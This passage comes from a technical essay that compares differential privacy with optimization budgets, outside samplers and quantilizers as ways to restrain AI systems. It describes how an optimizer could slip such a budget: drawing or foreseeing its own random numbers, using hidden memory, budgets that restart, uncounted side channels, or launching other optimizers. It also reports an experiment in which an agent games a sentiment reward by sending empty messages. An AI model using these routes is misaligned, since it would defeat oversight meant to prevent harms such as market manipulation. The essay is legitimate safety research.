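Within that limit, she can be as hostile as she likes. She may already know every record except Mr. X's, and she may combine the answers with gossip, newspapers or databases that don't exist yet. She may also have unlimited computing power. Most encryption relies on some calculation being too slow, but differential privacy bounds the probabilities of the answers, so a faster computer doesn't weaken it.

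Dwork and Roth also explain why privacy can't simply copy encryption. The sender of an encrypted message can hide everything from the eavesdropper because the intended receiver is someone else. The curator deals with a single analyst, who needs the answers but may also misuse them, so hiding everything from her would make the database useless. Designers of an AI system have the same problem, because they want the optimizer to raise the proxy reward but fear the harm that raising it can cause.

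### Randomness that the analyst cannot see

No useful guarantee of this kind is possible without randomness, and Dwork and Roth sketch a proof. If a curator adds no noise, and some question has different answers on two databases, then changing the first database into the second, one row at a time, must change the answer at some step. The databases before and after that step differ in a single row. An analyst who knows the database is one of those two learns that row from the answer.

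Adding noise doesn't help if the analyst can see it. In the sickle cell example, the curator published 104 when the true count was 100. An analyst who knows that the noise was +4 can subtract it to get the exact count, so the 10.5 percent bound no longer applies to her.

An optimization budget also requires randomness. If a policy always takes action a in some situation, its log-ratio there is ln(1/π₀(a)), where π₀ is the reference policy. Under a cap of ln 10, it can do this only if the reference policy takes a at least a tenth of the time. With rarer actions, the optimized policy has to choose partly at random, and somebody has to supply the randomness.

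The budget can fail completely if the system supplies its own random draws. Suppose the reference policy places a manipulative order 1 percent of the time, and the trading system reports the same probability. The system can keep drawing until the manipulative order comes up, which takes 100 tries on average. The recorded log-ratio is zero because the reported probabilities match the reference policy's, but the system places the order every time.

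Seeing the random number in advance helps the system as much as choosing it would. A common way to sample is to give each action a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to its probability, and take the action whose stretch contains a random number. A system that knows the next number will be 0.734 can give the manipulative order the stretch from 0.73 to 0.74. The stated probabilities are again correct, and the order again goes through. To prevent this, whoever draws the number has to do so after the system submits its list.

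### Who fills these roles for an AI system

The table compares two arrangements for an AI system with the one in differential privacy.

| Task | Differential privacy | System that reports on itself | Outside sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the random numbers | Curator | System | Sampler |
| Computes the probabilities | Curator | System | Sampler, from the model's stated probabilities and its own copy of the reference policy |
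| Keeps the running total | Curator | System | Sampler |
| Steps in when the budget runs out | Curator, by refusing to answer | System | Sampler, by switching to the reference policy |
| Party to be limited | Analyst | System | Model |

A system's reports about its own optimization are hard to check from its actions. Suppose a system reports that it copied the reference policy in all 1,000 of its decisions, but in one of them it was certain to place the manipulative order. The reference policy places that order 1% of the time, so the true log-ratio for that decision is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A system that copied the reference policy every time would place about ten such orders, so one more doesn't stand out.

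An overseer with a copy of the reference policy could ignore the reports and deduct the most that each action could have used, which is ln(1/π₀(a)). This is safe because no probability exceeds 1, but it wastes much of the budget. If the reference policy chooses evenly among 100 actions, the overseer deducts 4.6 nats for every decision, even when the system is imitating the reference policy, so a budget of 10 nats would last for two decisions.

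An outside sampler avoids this waste. In a language model, the neural network produces a probability for each possible next token, and ordinary software draws the token. A separate organization could run that software alongside a copy of the reference model. It wouldn't need to check whether the stated probabilities match the model's actual policy, because it would draw the actions from those probabilities, which makes them the policy.

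The sampler can also enforce a cap on max-divergence, by a method we construct here. It draws an action from the model's stated probabilities and accepts it with probability

min( 1, (e^ε − 1) · π₀(a)/π(a) ).

A draw from the reference policy replaces each rejected action. Accepted draws make an action at most e^ε − 1 times as likely as under the reference policy, and replacements add at most the reference probability itself, so the total is at most e^ε times the reference probability. For example, if ε = ln 10, an action has a reference probability of one in a million, and the model proposes it half the time, then accepted draws produce it 9 times in a million and replacements produce it at most once in a million.

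The hard cap described earlier comes from drawing three actions from the reference policy and taking one. It is even simpler to enforce if an outside sampler draws the actions and the model only picks among them. The cap then holds however hostile or clever the model is, and the sampler doesn't have to compute any probabilities. Of all the arrangements for an AI system, this one is closest to the trusted curator. In both cases, the bound holds against unlimited computing power because it concerns a draw that the other party can't influence.

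Even with a sound reference policy, the sampler is more exposed than the curator. Differential privacy allows the analyst unlimited computation but gives her no way to tamper with the curator. An optimizer acts in the world, so it may be able to attack the sampler's computer or staff. The budget gives some protection because it limits the probability of these attacks, as it does for any other consequence. If the reference policy would disable the sampler in one run in a million, a total cap of ln 10 limits the optimized policy to 10 in a million. This bound covers only attacks made through sampled actions, and it assumes that the sampler has no bugs, which has sometimes been false for curators of real databases.

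### When nobody trusts the curator

Local differential privacy is one of several ways to do without a trusted curator. Each person randomizes her own record before handing it over. Dwork and Roth describe an early version, randomized response, which social scientists developed for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A person who has done the thing says yes three-quarters of the time, and anyone else says yes a quarter of the time. Neither answer is more than three times as likely from one as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. To estimate the true share, the researcher doubles the share of yes answers and subtracts one-half.

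*A glossary of differential privacy terms* notes that local methods are typically much less accurate than a curator because every record needs its own noise. We calculate that if a million people answer this way and 100 of them carry the sickle cell trait, the estimate has a standard error of about 870 people, too large to distinguish 100 carriers from none. A curator adding Laplace noise at the same ε would be off by about 1 person on average.

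Local differential privacy works because the noise protects the person who adds it, so that person has a reason to add it. An AI system that adds its own noise is restrained by that noise, so it has the opposite incentive. Copying local privacy literally would therefore reproduce the self-reporting system.

A better counterpart to local privacy would have the recipients of the system's actions do the sampling. A stock exchange, a bank and an email provider could each run a sampler for whatever the system sends them, and nobody would have to trust a single overseer. But their caps would add up unless they shared a running total. If ten recipients each allowed ln 10, a plan that used all ten could become 10 billion times as likely. Many of the people whom a market crash would hurt also have no sampler, whereas in local privacy each person starts out holding her own record.

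Distributed differential privacy sits between the local and central forms. People run a joint computation on their data, and the collector sees only the result. This typically requires much less noise than the local form. Dwork and Roth mention cryptographic protocols that let the participants replace the curator altogether. For an optimization budget, several organizations could share the sampler's most sensitive job, drawing the random number. Each organization picks a number between 0 and 1 and seals it. They then open all the numbers, add them, and keep the part after the decimal point. The result is random if even one organization picks at random, whatever the others pick.

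Verifiable differential privacy keeps the curator but requires it to prove cryptographically that a published answer is the true answer plus properly drawn noise. In one approach, the curator first commits to the data and some secret random bits. The analyst then sends her own random bits, and the two sets are combined to produce the noise. Because the curator commits before seeing the analyst's bits, it can't choose convenient noise. The analyst can't subtract the noise because she never sees the curator's bits. The curator then proves that the arithmetic is correct with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

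The counterpart for an AI system looks simpler, because nothing has to stay secret once the system has acted. Its operator would commit to a sealed list of probabilities and a random number, the overseer would reply with another random number, and the two numbers together would determine the action. The operator would then reveal the sealed values, and anyone with the reference policy could check the action and the amount deducted from the budget. But the proof would cover only that action and wouldn't rule out that the system had taken others.

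### An analyst who optimizes against a score

Differential privacy already restrains a party that optimizes against a score in one well-studied setting. In Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, the organizers score each submitted model on a fixed test set, and entrants use the scores to improve their next submission. At the end, the organizers score the best entries on data that nobody has used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) report in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the two sets of scores often reveal significant overfitting, because the models have adapted to accidents of the first test set. Entrants can even climb the leaderboard using only the scores, without looking at the training data, according to work by Blum and Hardt that Smith (2017) cites in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

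Smith gives an example with purely random data. Each record has a yes-or-no label and many yes-or-no features, all unrelated to the label. An analyst asks how often each feature matches the label, keeps the features that match more than half the time, and predicts new labels by majority vote among them. The true success rate is 50 percent, but the rate measured on the original records is 55 percent with one question for every ten records and 67 percent with one question per record.

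Exact answers cause this problem because they carry too much information about the sample. In an extreme case, an analyst can cause it with two questions. She designs the first so that the last digits of the answer encode every record. She then asks for the average of a function that equals 1 on those records and 0 everywhere else. That average is 1 in the sample and close to 0 in the population.

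### From privacy to generalization

A differentially private server prevents this kind of overfitting. Let φ be a function with values between 0 and 1, such as one that equals 1 when a classifier gets a record right, and let the sample contain n independent draws from the population. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of their results, state that if an ε-differentially private procedure chose φ using the sample, then

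Pr[ |population average of φ − sample average of φ| > ε ] ≤ 6e^(−ε²n).

With 10,000 records and ε = 0.05, the chance that the two averages differ by more than 0.05 is less than one in 10 billion.

The proof of a weaker version works much like a cap on max-divergence. Imagine a second analyst who chooses φ in the same way but from a different sample. Her φ is independent of the first sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that its average there is too high by more than τ is at most e^(−2τ²n). Any two samples differ in at most n records. Swapping the records one at a time therefore changes the probability of choosing any given φ by a factor of at most e^(εn). The real analyst overfits with probability at most

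e^(εn) · e^(−2τ²n),

which is e^(−τ²n) when ε = τ². For τ = 0.05 this argument needs an ε of 0.0025, 20 times stricter than the full theorem, which also uses the fact that the records are independent.

In this proof, the analyst who hasn't seen the sample serves as the reference policy, overfitting is the rare disaster, and εn is the cap on the log-ratio. The cap holds for any analyst because it follows from the definition of neighbouring datasets, whereas the designers of an optimization budget have to measure or enforce it for each policy.

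Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call the largest log-ratio "max-information" and measure it in bits. They warn that bounding its average, the more familiar mutual information, isn't enough to keep bad events rare. By their formula, one bit of mutual information can raise an event's probability from one in a million to 2.5 percent. Mutual information is a KL divergence, and KL budgets have the same weakness.

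The theorem covers functions chosen by a private procedure. It also applies to an analyst who chooses them however she likes, as long as she sees the sample only through differentially private answers. Any question she comes up with is then a computation on those answers, so her choice is private too, by the post-processing property. Smith observes that an adaptive analyst effectively becomes part of the mechanism. Earlier stability guarantees, which limited how far one changed record could move an algorithm's output, could fail when an analyst ran several stable algorithms in a row and used each result to guide the next.

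This protection requires adding noise, which makes the answers match the sample less closely. Exact answers give no protection against overfitting, while a constant answer can't overfit but gives the analyst no information. Smith reports that with exact answers to k adaptive questions about n records, the error can grow like √(k/n), whereas suitable normally distributed noise keeps it to about k^(1/4)/√n. Leaving out constant factors, 10,000 questions about a million records give errors of 0.1 with exact answers and 0.01 with noisy ones.

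Dwork and colleagues also prove that limiting the bits of feedback limits overfitting. After b yes-or-no answers, the analyst could have received only 2^b different sets of answers, so her chance of overfitting is at most 2^b times what it would be for a function fixed in advance. With 10,000 records, a tolerance of 0.05 and 40 such answers, the bound is about 2 in 10 billion. This guarantee doesn't require randomness in the answers, but a guarantee that protects individual records does.

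### The reusable holdout

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, which they can use freely, and a holdout set for checking the results. Each check reveals something about the holdout set, so strictly speaking the set is good for only one round of checking. *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 article in *Science* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes an algorithm called Thresholdout for reusing it. The algorithm runs on a server that holds both sets and lets the analyst see only the training set.

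1. The server sets a threshold, adds noise to it, and sets a budget B for the number of failed checks.
2. The analyst submits a function φ, and the server computes its average on each set.
3. If the averages differ by less than the threshold, with fresh noise added for this comparison, the server returns the training average. The analyst could have computed that figure herself, so she learns only that φ passed.
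4. If they differ by more, the server returns the holdout average plus noise, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces B by one. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

Thresholdout is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn), where B is the number of failed checks allowed, n is the size of the holdout set and σ sets the scale of the noise. The total number of queries doesn't appear in the formula because checks that pass don't count toward B, so it can grow exponentially with n as long as the number of failed checks grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout*, a later paper, describes the method as allowing "only" quadratically many adaptive queries, but in the theorem that limit applies to failed checks.

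The constants in the theorem are large. Suppose the analyst wants every answer to be within 0.1 of the truth, with 95 percent confidence, and allows for ten failed checks. By our calculation, the theorem requires a holdout set of about 17 million records for 1,000 questions, while using a fresh batch of data for each question would take only about 530,000 in all. For a million questions, the theorem requires about 28 million records and fresh batches about 875 million, so the theorem requires less data only when there are a great many questions. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the values in the proof for direct use.

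The experiments used artificial data with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 attributes. In the first, every attribute was random noise and every label was a coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label on the training and holdout sets. She kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero, chose the k with the strongest training correlations, and predicted each label by a vote among them.

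With the ordinary holdout and k = 500, the classifier appeared to be right more than 63 percent of the time on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. Our own calculation gives the same figure. About 5 percent of useless attributes pass the test by luck, or roughly 500 of the 10,000. Their holdout correlations average 1.5 standard deviations, and a vote among 500 such attributes is right on 63 percent of the holdout records. Because the attributes were selected partly on the basis of the holdout set, it could no longer be used to show that they were useless.

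When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, with a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and she still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise hadn't stopped her from learning real patterns.

The experiments are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they used a lower threshold and tolerance than the proof requires, and normal noise instead of Laplace noise. The analyst also followed a fixed procedure and wasn't trying to defeat the server. Against an adversary, every design faces limits. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that accurately answers more than about n² adaptive questions needs a running time exponential in the number of attributes. Thresholdout avoids this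 limit by answering from the holdout set only when a check fails.

### A noisy server for the proxy reward

A trusted server could do the same for an AI system's proxy reward. Suppose a developer trains a system to write code and scores it by the share of automatic tests it passes. The server holds 10,000 coding tasks with their tests. Each time the optimizer submits a policy, the server returns the average score plus noise and deducts from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. As long as the optimizer has no other access to those tasks, policies that score well on them will score about as well on new tasks of the same kind, even if the optimizer is hostile and has unlimited computing power.

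Such a server limits what the optimizer learns about the sample. For systems that take many steps, it could work together with an optimization budget, which limits what the optimizer does. Suppose the records are complete histories of the reference policy's behaviour. The server can estimate another policy's average reward by weighting each history's reward by the ratio of the history's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. If a cap on max-divergence keeps the log of this ratio at or below B, no weight exceeds e^B. Dividing the weighted rewards by e^B brings them back between 0 and 1, where the theorems apply. Scaling the estimate back up multiplies the error by e^B, so a tolerance of 0.001 becomes 0.01 when B is ln 10.

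Averages also reveal little about rare disasters. An answer accurate to within 0.01 is too coarse to distinguish a policy that deletes the user's files once in 1,000 tasks from one that never does, even if the proxy scores each deletion as zero.

The theorem extends results from the sample to the population, but those results are always proxy scores. Suppose the tests fail to detect security holes, both on these tasks and on all others like them. A policy could pass 90 percent of the tests while writing acceptable code only 40 percent of the time. The server would report a score of about 0.9, which is the correct population average of the proxy. Using 10 million tasks instead of 10,000 could reduce the noise in that score, but the gap would still be 50 percentage points. Likewise, the boat that circles for bonuses would get a high score in a race it had never seen.

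## Arguments about memory and uncounted channels

An outside sampler can only add up the log-ratios of actions that pass through it. Every composition theorem, for privacy or for optimization, requires the total to include every output that matters. For example, adding up the privacy losses of 50 published tables doesn't limit what an analyst can learn from a 51st table that the curator forgot to count.

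The chain rule shows what such an omission does. Suppose that at each step the system takes an action a_t, which the sampler counts, and also has some other effect c_t, which nobody counts. The full divergence is then

Σ_t E_π[ KL( π(a_t | h_t) ‖ π₀(a_t | h_t) ) ] + Σ_t E_π[ KL( π(c_t | h_t, a_t) ‖ π₀(c_t | h_t, a_t) ) ],

where the history h_t includes the earlier uncounted effects. The sampler keeps the first sum within the budget. The second sum can be any size, even infinite.

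The account can also mislead people even when every entry is correct, either because the total is reset to zero too often or because people look at single entries instead of the total.

### Budgets that restart

Developers usually train and test AI systems in episodes, such as one conversation or one trading day. The simplest kind of budget gives each episode its own allowance. If the allowance is 1 nat, a system can use 100 nats over 100 episodes without exceeding the allowance in any of them.

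How much this matters depends on what carries over from one episode to the next. If a trading system starts each day with a fresh account and no record of the day before, it can't carry out a plan that takes longer than a day. If it keeps notes, or if its positions stay open overnight, it can spread a plan over 100 daily steps. Suppose the reference policy takes each day's step with probability 1/e, or about 37 percent. An optimized policy that always takes the step uses exactly 1 nat a day, whether the budget caps KL divergence or max-divergence. It completes the plan every time, while the reference policy would complete it about once in 10^43 runs.

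A policy doesn't need notes from earlier days to cause a disaster that fits into one day. For such a disaster, the effect of restarting the budget each day depends on the choice of divergence. Suppose the reference policy's risk is one in a million each day, or about 1 in 10,000 over 100 days. A max-divergence cap of 1 nat a day lets the 100-day risk rise to 2.7 in 10,000. A single 1-nat cap for the whole period gives the same limit, so daily restarts add no risk. But a KL budget of 1 nat a day allows a 9.5 percent risk every day, which would make the disaster almost certain within 100 days. A single KL budget of 1 nat for the whole period would limit the risk to 15.5 percent.

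### A reference policy that responds to the optimizer's history

A reference policy's probabilities depend on the history so far, and after the first decision, part of that history is the optimizer's own doing.

Suppose a developer trains a reference policy on the records of 1,000 traders. One reckless trader places a certain risky order every day, and the other 999 place it on 1 percent of days. The resulting model imitates a trader whose identity is not specified, so at first it gives the risky order a probability of about 1.1 percent. If the optimized policy then places the order every day, the history increasingly resembles the reckless trader's, and the reference policy gives the order a higher probability.

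| Day | Reference probability of the risky order | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.51 nats |
| 2 | 10.0% | 2.30 nats |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.09 nats |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 nats |

The chain rule correctly gives a total that never exceeds ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, however long the system continues. The reference policy would behave like the reckless trader in 1 run in 1,000, so making that behaviour certain takes ln 1,000 nats. But someone who checks only day 50 will find no difference between the two policies, and the average over 1,000 days is just 0.007 nats a day.

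In Cohen and colleagues' theorem on unprecedented events, switching to a reward-maximizing policy also uses the optimization budget only once. In their experiment, most of a language model's budget use came early.

Changes in the world can have the same effect as changes in the reference policy's predictions. For example, the reference policy might build up an enormous shareholding in 1 run in 1,000. When prices fall it sells quickly, as a sensible trader might, and half the time this causes a crash. An optimized policy that always builds up the shareholding and then copies the reference policy causes a crash in half of all runs instead of 1 in 2,000, even though every log-ratio after the purchase is zero. A max-divergence cap of ln 10 on the whole run would limit crashes to 1 run in 200, because it would limit how often the policy could make the purchase.

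These examples are much worse if the budget also restarts. If the total resets to zero on day 5, the sampler loses its record of the 6.91 nats and adds almost nothing to the total for the risky orders that follow.

Ignoring the history would make the reference policy useless, though. A trader who owns shares has to act differently from one who doesn't, and a chatbot has to answer the question someone just asked.

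### Effects outside the modelled actions

The chain rule treats a system as receiving observations and sending out actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning, instead describes a real agent as a physical system inside the environment it acts on, made of parts that can change. A computer that chooses trades also takes time, uses electricity and writes to its own memory. These effects may influence what happens next, but they aren't on the sampler's list of actions.

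The post-processing guarantee doesn't apply to uncounted channels. It requires that, given the counted actions, every consequence has the same probability under the optimized policy as under the reference policy. Suppose a system's counted actions match the reference policy exactly, but some uncounted effect of its computation determines whether the market crashes. If the reference policy has that effect once in a million runs and the optimized policy always has it, the chance of a crash goes from one in a million to certain while the recorded total stays at zero, so tightening the budget wouldn't help. Uncounted channels have undermined deployed privacy systems and played a part in the AI agent incidents of 2026.

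Designers can limit a channel they know about without monitoring its contents. If the channel carries at most n bits, and the reference policy would fill it with random bits, no message can become more than 2^n times as likely as it was under that policy. The channel then adds at most n ln 2 nats to the total log-ratio, or 6.9 nats for ten bits. This raises the question of whether a limit on the length of a system's output could replace the divergence budget.

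### Quantilizers and optimizers limited to n bits

One critic of quantilizers argues on an alignment research forum that the two kinds of limit are nearly equivalent, in that a 2^−n-quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in n bits. With n = 20, the quantilizer samples from the top millionth of the reference policy's strategies, and the optimizer picks the best of about a million descriptions. The claim allows for a number of extra bits that doesn't grow with n.

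The argument assumes that the agent can express strategies as computer programs, either directly or by typing them on a computer in the environment. It also assumes that the reference policy assigns any strategy with an n-bit description a probability of roughly 2^−n or more. A reference policy that runs random bits as a program meets this condition, provided that no program is the beginning of a longer one.

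The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Let s be the best strategy with an n-bit description. The reference policy picks s with probability at least 2^−n, so strategies that score at least as well as s make up at least a fraction 2^−n of the reference distribution. A 2^−n-quantilizer samples only from the top 2^−n of that distribution, so every strategy it might choose scores at least as well as s.

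The argument in the other direction uses a pseudo-random generator, a short program that produces a fixed sequence of strategies resembling independent draws from the reference policy. About one in every 2^n of these strategies belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction. The chance that none of the first 8 × 2^n strategies belongs to it is about e^−8, or 1 in 3,000. Specifying a strategy's position among these takes n + 3 bits, and the generator and the instruction to carry out the strategy add a fixed number more. So an optimizer with slightly more than n bits can describe a strategy that the quantilizer might have chosen.

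The critic concludes that quantilizers are a failure because alignment researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and they were generally dissatisfied with the idea.

This conclusion depends heavily on the reference policy. The second half of the argument still works if the generator samples from a model of human behaviour. The optimizer then uses its n bits to choose which sample to carry out. For example, if it picks the best of three actions drawn from the reference policy, its message is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

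The first half doesn't carry over, because a short message can be very unlikely to come from a person. Five characters of text take 40 bits. Suppose a five-character command would wreck a trading platform, and the human traders would type it with probability 10^−30. An optimizer limited to 40 bits could send it every time, whereas a 2^−40-quantilizer based on the traders would send it at most about once in 10^18 tries.

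The equivalence therefore holds for random programs, which would be a strange choice of trusted policy because nearly everything they do is useless. A robot that carried out random motor commands, for example, would mostly twitch. A quantilizer based on random programs would need an extremely small q to do anything worthwhile, and because its limit on hidden costs is proportional to 1/q, that limit would be very high.

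Even where it holds, the equivalence concerns only how well the chosen strategies score. Two systems can choose the same strategy through different computations, and those computations can have different uncounted effects.

### Short outputs that start other optimizers

A short message can start a computer search that runs for a year. A system could therefore stay within a limit on its own output or divergence and leave most of the optimizing to something else.

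*Mild optimization*, a wiki page on AI systems that don't pursue their goals too hard, illustrates this problem with a system that has to paint one car pink. The page argues that if the system builds a second AI that optimizes as hard as it can, this shouldn't count as mild, even if building it takes little effort. It would treat optimization by any processes the first system deliberately creates as the first system's own.

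Log-ratios can't provide that measure, because they depend on how likely the system was to start a process, not on what the process does afterwards. It would also be hard to decide which processes to include. According to the page, even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a target.

Supporters of quantilizers can reply that the quantilizer guarantee doesn't require such a measure. Starting another optimizer is an action, and whatever that optimizer does is a consequence of the action. If the reference policy starts a dangerous one in one decision in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 does so in at most one decision in a million. However large the harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1,000 times the reference policy's.

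*Mild optimization* contrasts quantilizers with satisficers, which accept any plan whose expected score is above a threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would accept a plan to turn itself into a maximizer, since that plan also scores above 0.95, and nothing limits how likely the satisficer is to pick it. A quantilizer acts as though an adversary could make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as the expected harm if the agent did nothing stays under a limit. The adversary could make outcomes that are very unlikely without the agent terrible and still stay under that limit, so the quantilizer avoids putting all its probability on one of them.

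However, the reply only works if the reference policy almost never starts a dangerous optimizer. Starting one may earn a very high proxy reward, which would put that action at the top of the quantilizer's ranking. If the reference policy starts one in 1 decision in 1,000, and doing so outranks every other action, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will always start one. A reference policy learned from software engineers, who run optimizing programs all the time, could easily reach that frequency. A reference policy that samples random programs is no better, because any optimizer with a k-bit description has a probability of at least 2^−k. Random programs are also the case in which the n-bit equivalence holds, so the critic's objection stands in that case.

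A KL budget makes the reply weaker still, because it restricts rare actions so loosely.

### Hidden state in training and in optimization

Leaving something out of an optimization account makes the total too small, whereas the usual account in privacy research can be too large because it includes things that outsiders never see.

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, study a training method that improves a model in many small steps and adds random noise at each one. Composition theorems add up the privacy loss as if the developer published the model after every step, although an outsider may see only the finished version. Chourasia and colleagues prove that if the intermediate versions stay secret, the privacy loss levels off instead of growing with the number of steps. After K steps, the Rényi divergence of order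 α between models trained on neighbouring datasets is at most

(αS²/(λσ²n²)) · (1 − e^(−ληK/2)).

Here n is the number of records, S is the most that one record can change the sum of the gradients (the directions of improvement), σ sets the amount of noise and η is the step size. The result requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, and λ measures how strongly it curves. The composition bound is αS²ηK/(4σ²n²), which grows without limit as K increases.

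For one of the plotted settings (α = 10, λ = 1, S = 4, n = 5,000, σ = η = 0.02), we calculate that the composition bound reaches 0.8 after 10,000 steps, while the new bound never exceeds 0.016. The composition bound is lower for about the first 160 steps.

The privacy loss levels off because each step pulls the model towards the bottom of the bowl. This shrinks the difference that one person's record made earlier, and fresh noise helps hide the rest. Chourasia and colleagues left open whether the same holds for deep learning, where loss functions aren't bowl-shaped, or for training on random batches of data. *Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) extends the approach to random batches, again assuming that nobody sees the model until training ends.

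In these analyses, the curator holds the hidden state, and hiding it gives the analyst less to work with. In optimization, the budget is supposed to restrain the optimizer, which holds its own hidden state, such as its memory.

Suppose the reference policy buys or sells with equal probability each day, regardless of what it did before. The optimized system flips one coin and remembers the result. If the coin lands heads, it buys every day for the next ten days, and otherwise it sells every day. Auditors who checked many copies of the system on any single day would find half of them buying and half selling, just like the reference policy. But the probability of ten purchases in a row, which may be enough to move the price, has risen from 1/1,024 to 1/2. The divergence over the ten days is 9 ln 2, or 6.2 nats.

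The chain rule captures all of this if each day's probabilities are conditional on the previous days, because the system's next action is certain after the first day. Daily audits that ignore the previous days miss it.

An outside sampler would also detect it. The system has to read its memory before stating its probabilities, so it would state a probability of 1 every day, and the sampler would count ln 2 each time, or 6.9 nats in all. This is slightly too high because the coin made the first day's action random, but an overestimate is safe. Hidden memory therefore doesn't invalidate the account if it affects the world only through sampled actions and the running total is never reset.

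If an optimizer's effects faded, as the influence of one record does in noisy training, a bound that levels off might also be possible. But money, software and written notes don't fade this way, and a system that plans for the long term has a reason to prefer effects that last.

### Lifetime budgets, erased memory and whole-run references

The most direct remedy for budgets that restart is a single budget for the system's lifetime. Cohen and colleagues define theirs this way, treating the agent's life as one episode. They also use the highest KL divergence over everything the agent might observe, instead of the average. If a trading system uses 10 nats only when a rare chance to manipulate the market comes up, as in the earlier example, this counts as 10 nats under their definition, not the average of 0.1.

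A lifetime budget requires someone to decide what counts as the same system. If a developer runs 1,000 copies, or replaces the system with a retrained version that inherits its notes, giving each copy or version its own budget would amount to another restart.

It also gives up a lot of performance. In the model with normally distributed rewards that Aouad and colleagues use, a budget of 1 nat for each of 100 separate choices allows a total gain of 141 standard deviations, while 1 nat spread evenly over all 100 allows 14. A system that uses up its budget early has to imitate the reference policy from then on.

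Developers could instead keep a separate budget for each episode and erase the system's memory between episodes. This suits self-contained tasks, such as reading a medical scan, but the system can't learn from its mistakes or continue yesterday's project. Erasing its memory also leaves its emails, open positions and installed software in place, and the system can find them in the next episode. Restarting the budget is justified only if the world starts each episode in much the same condition as if the reference policy had been acting all along.

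A whole-run reference policy addresses the problem of a history that the optimizer has shaped. The designers always compare complete runs from the first decision, rather than from a point the optimizer has already reached. One way to do this is to make the optimized choice only once. In the example of the 1,000 traders, the system could draw three at random, estimate which would earn the most, and imitate that trader from then on. The chance of imitating the reckless trader is at most 3 in 1,000, however long the system runs.

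This requires records that cover long periods, to keep the imitation accurate, and a way to compare the traders' long-run results in advance. It also limits the gain to the difference between an average trader and the best of three. The system can't take an opportunity on day 500 that the chosen trader wouldn't take.

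## Experiments on policies held to a divergence budget

A proof that some bad policy fits within a budget doesn't show that training will find it, but experiments can. Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing an optimization budget. They gave a language-model agent a fixed divergence budget, measured in nats, for a whole conversation.

### A teacher who says nothing

The agent plays a teacher exchanging messages with a student. The language model Mixtral, without any reward training, writes the student's replies and also serves as the teacher's reference policy. A small model scores the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and these scores are the agent's reward. The conversation ends at 256 tokens. In ordinary conversations, a happy-sounding student is a plausible sign of good teaching, so the experiment tests a mismatch between pleasing a student and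 teaching one.

Cohen and colleagues first tried a standard KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and with a larger penalty the agent never started to learn. They therefore built a budget into the agent. Before each token, the agent's neural network sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use. Software then blends the network's probabilities with Mixtral's so that the KL divergence for that token equals the chosen amount. After drawing the token, the software subtracts the token's actual log-ratio from the budget.

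This design is close to a privacy filter, but its check is weaker. The limit on each token applies to the average log-ratio, so a token whose log-ratio is above the average can take the conversation over budget. The design therefore doesn't cap max-divergence.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges take very few tokens, so more of them fit into a conversation and the rewards add up. The agents used much of their budget on the first few messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used hardly any of the budget. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges, which again used the budget only once. The 10-nat agents couldn't make that switch or ensure that every message was empty,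 but they used almost all their budget on silence and had moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often, although the lower divergence per token alone would suggest that both would behave more like Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token.

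To check whether the teaching had become worse, they had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first of each pair won, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
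| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

The differences are large, but the intervals make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each is about as wide as 300 independent comparisons would give, so they don't seem to allow for differences between the few training runs. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to get much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense if the aim is to find out what a competent optimizer does with 10 nats, but it means the win rates don't describe a typical training run.

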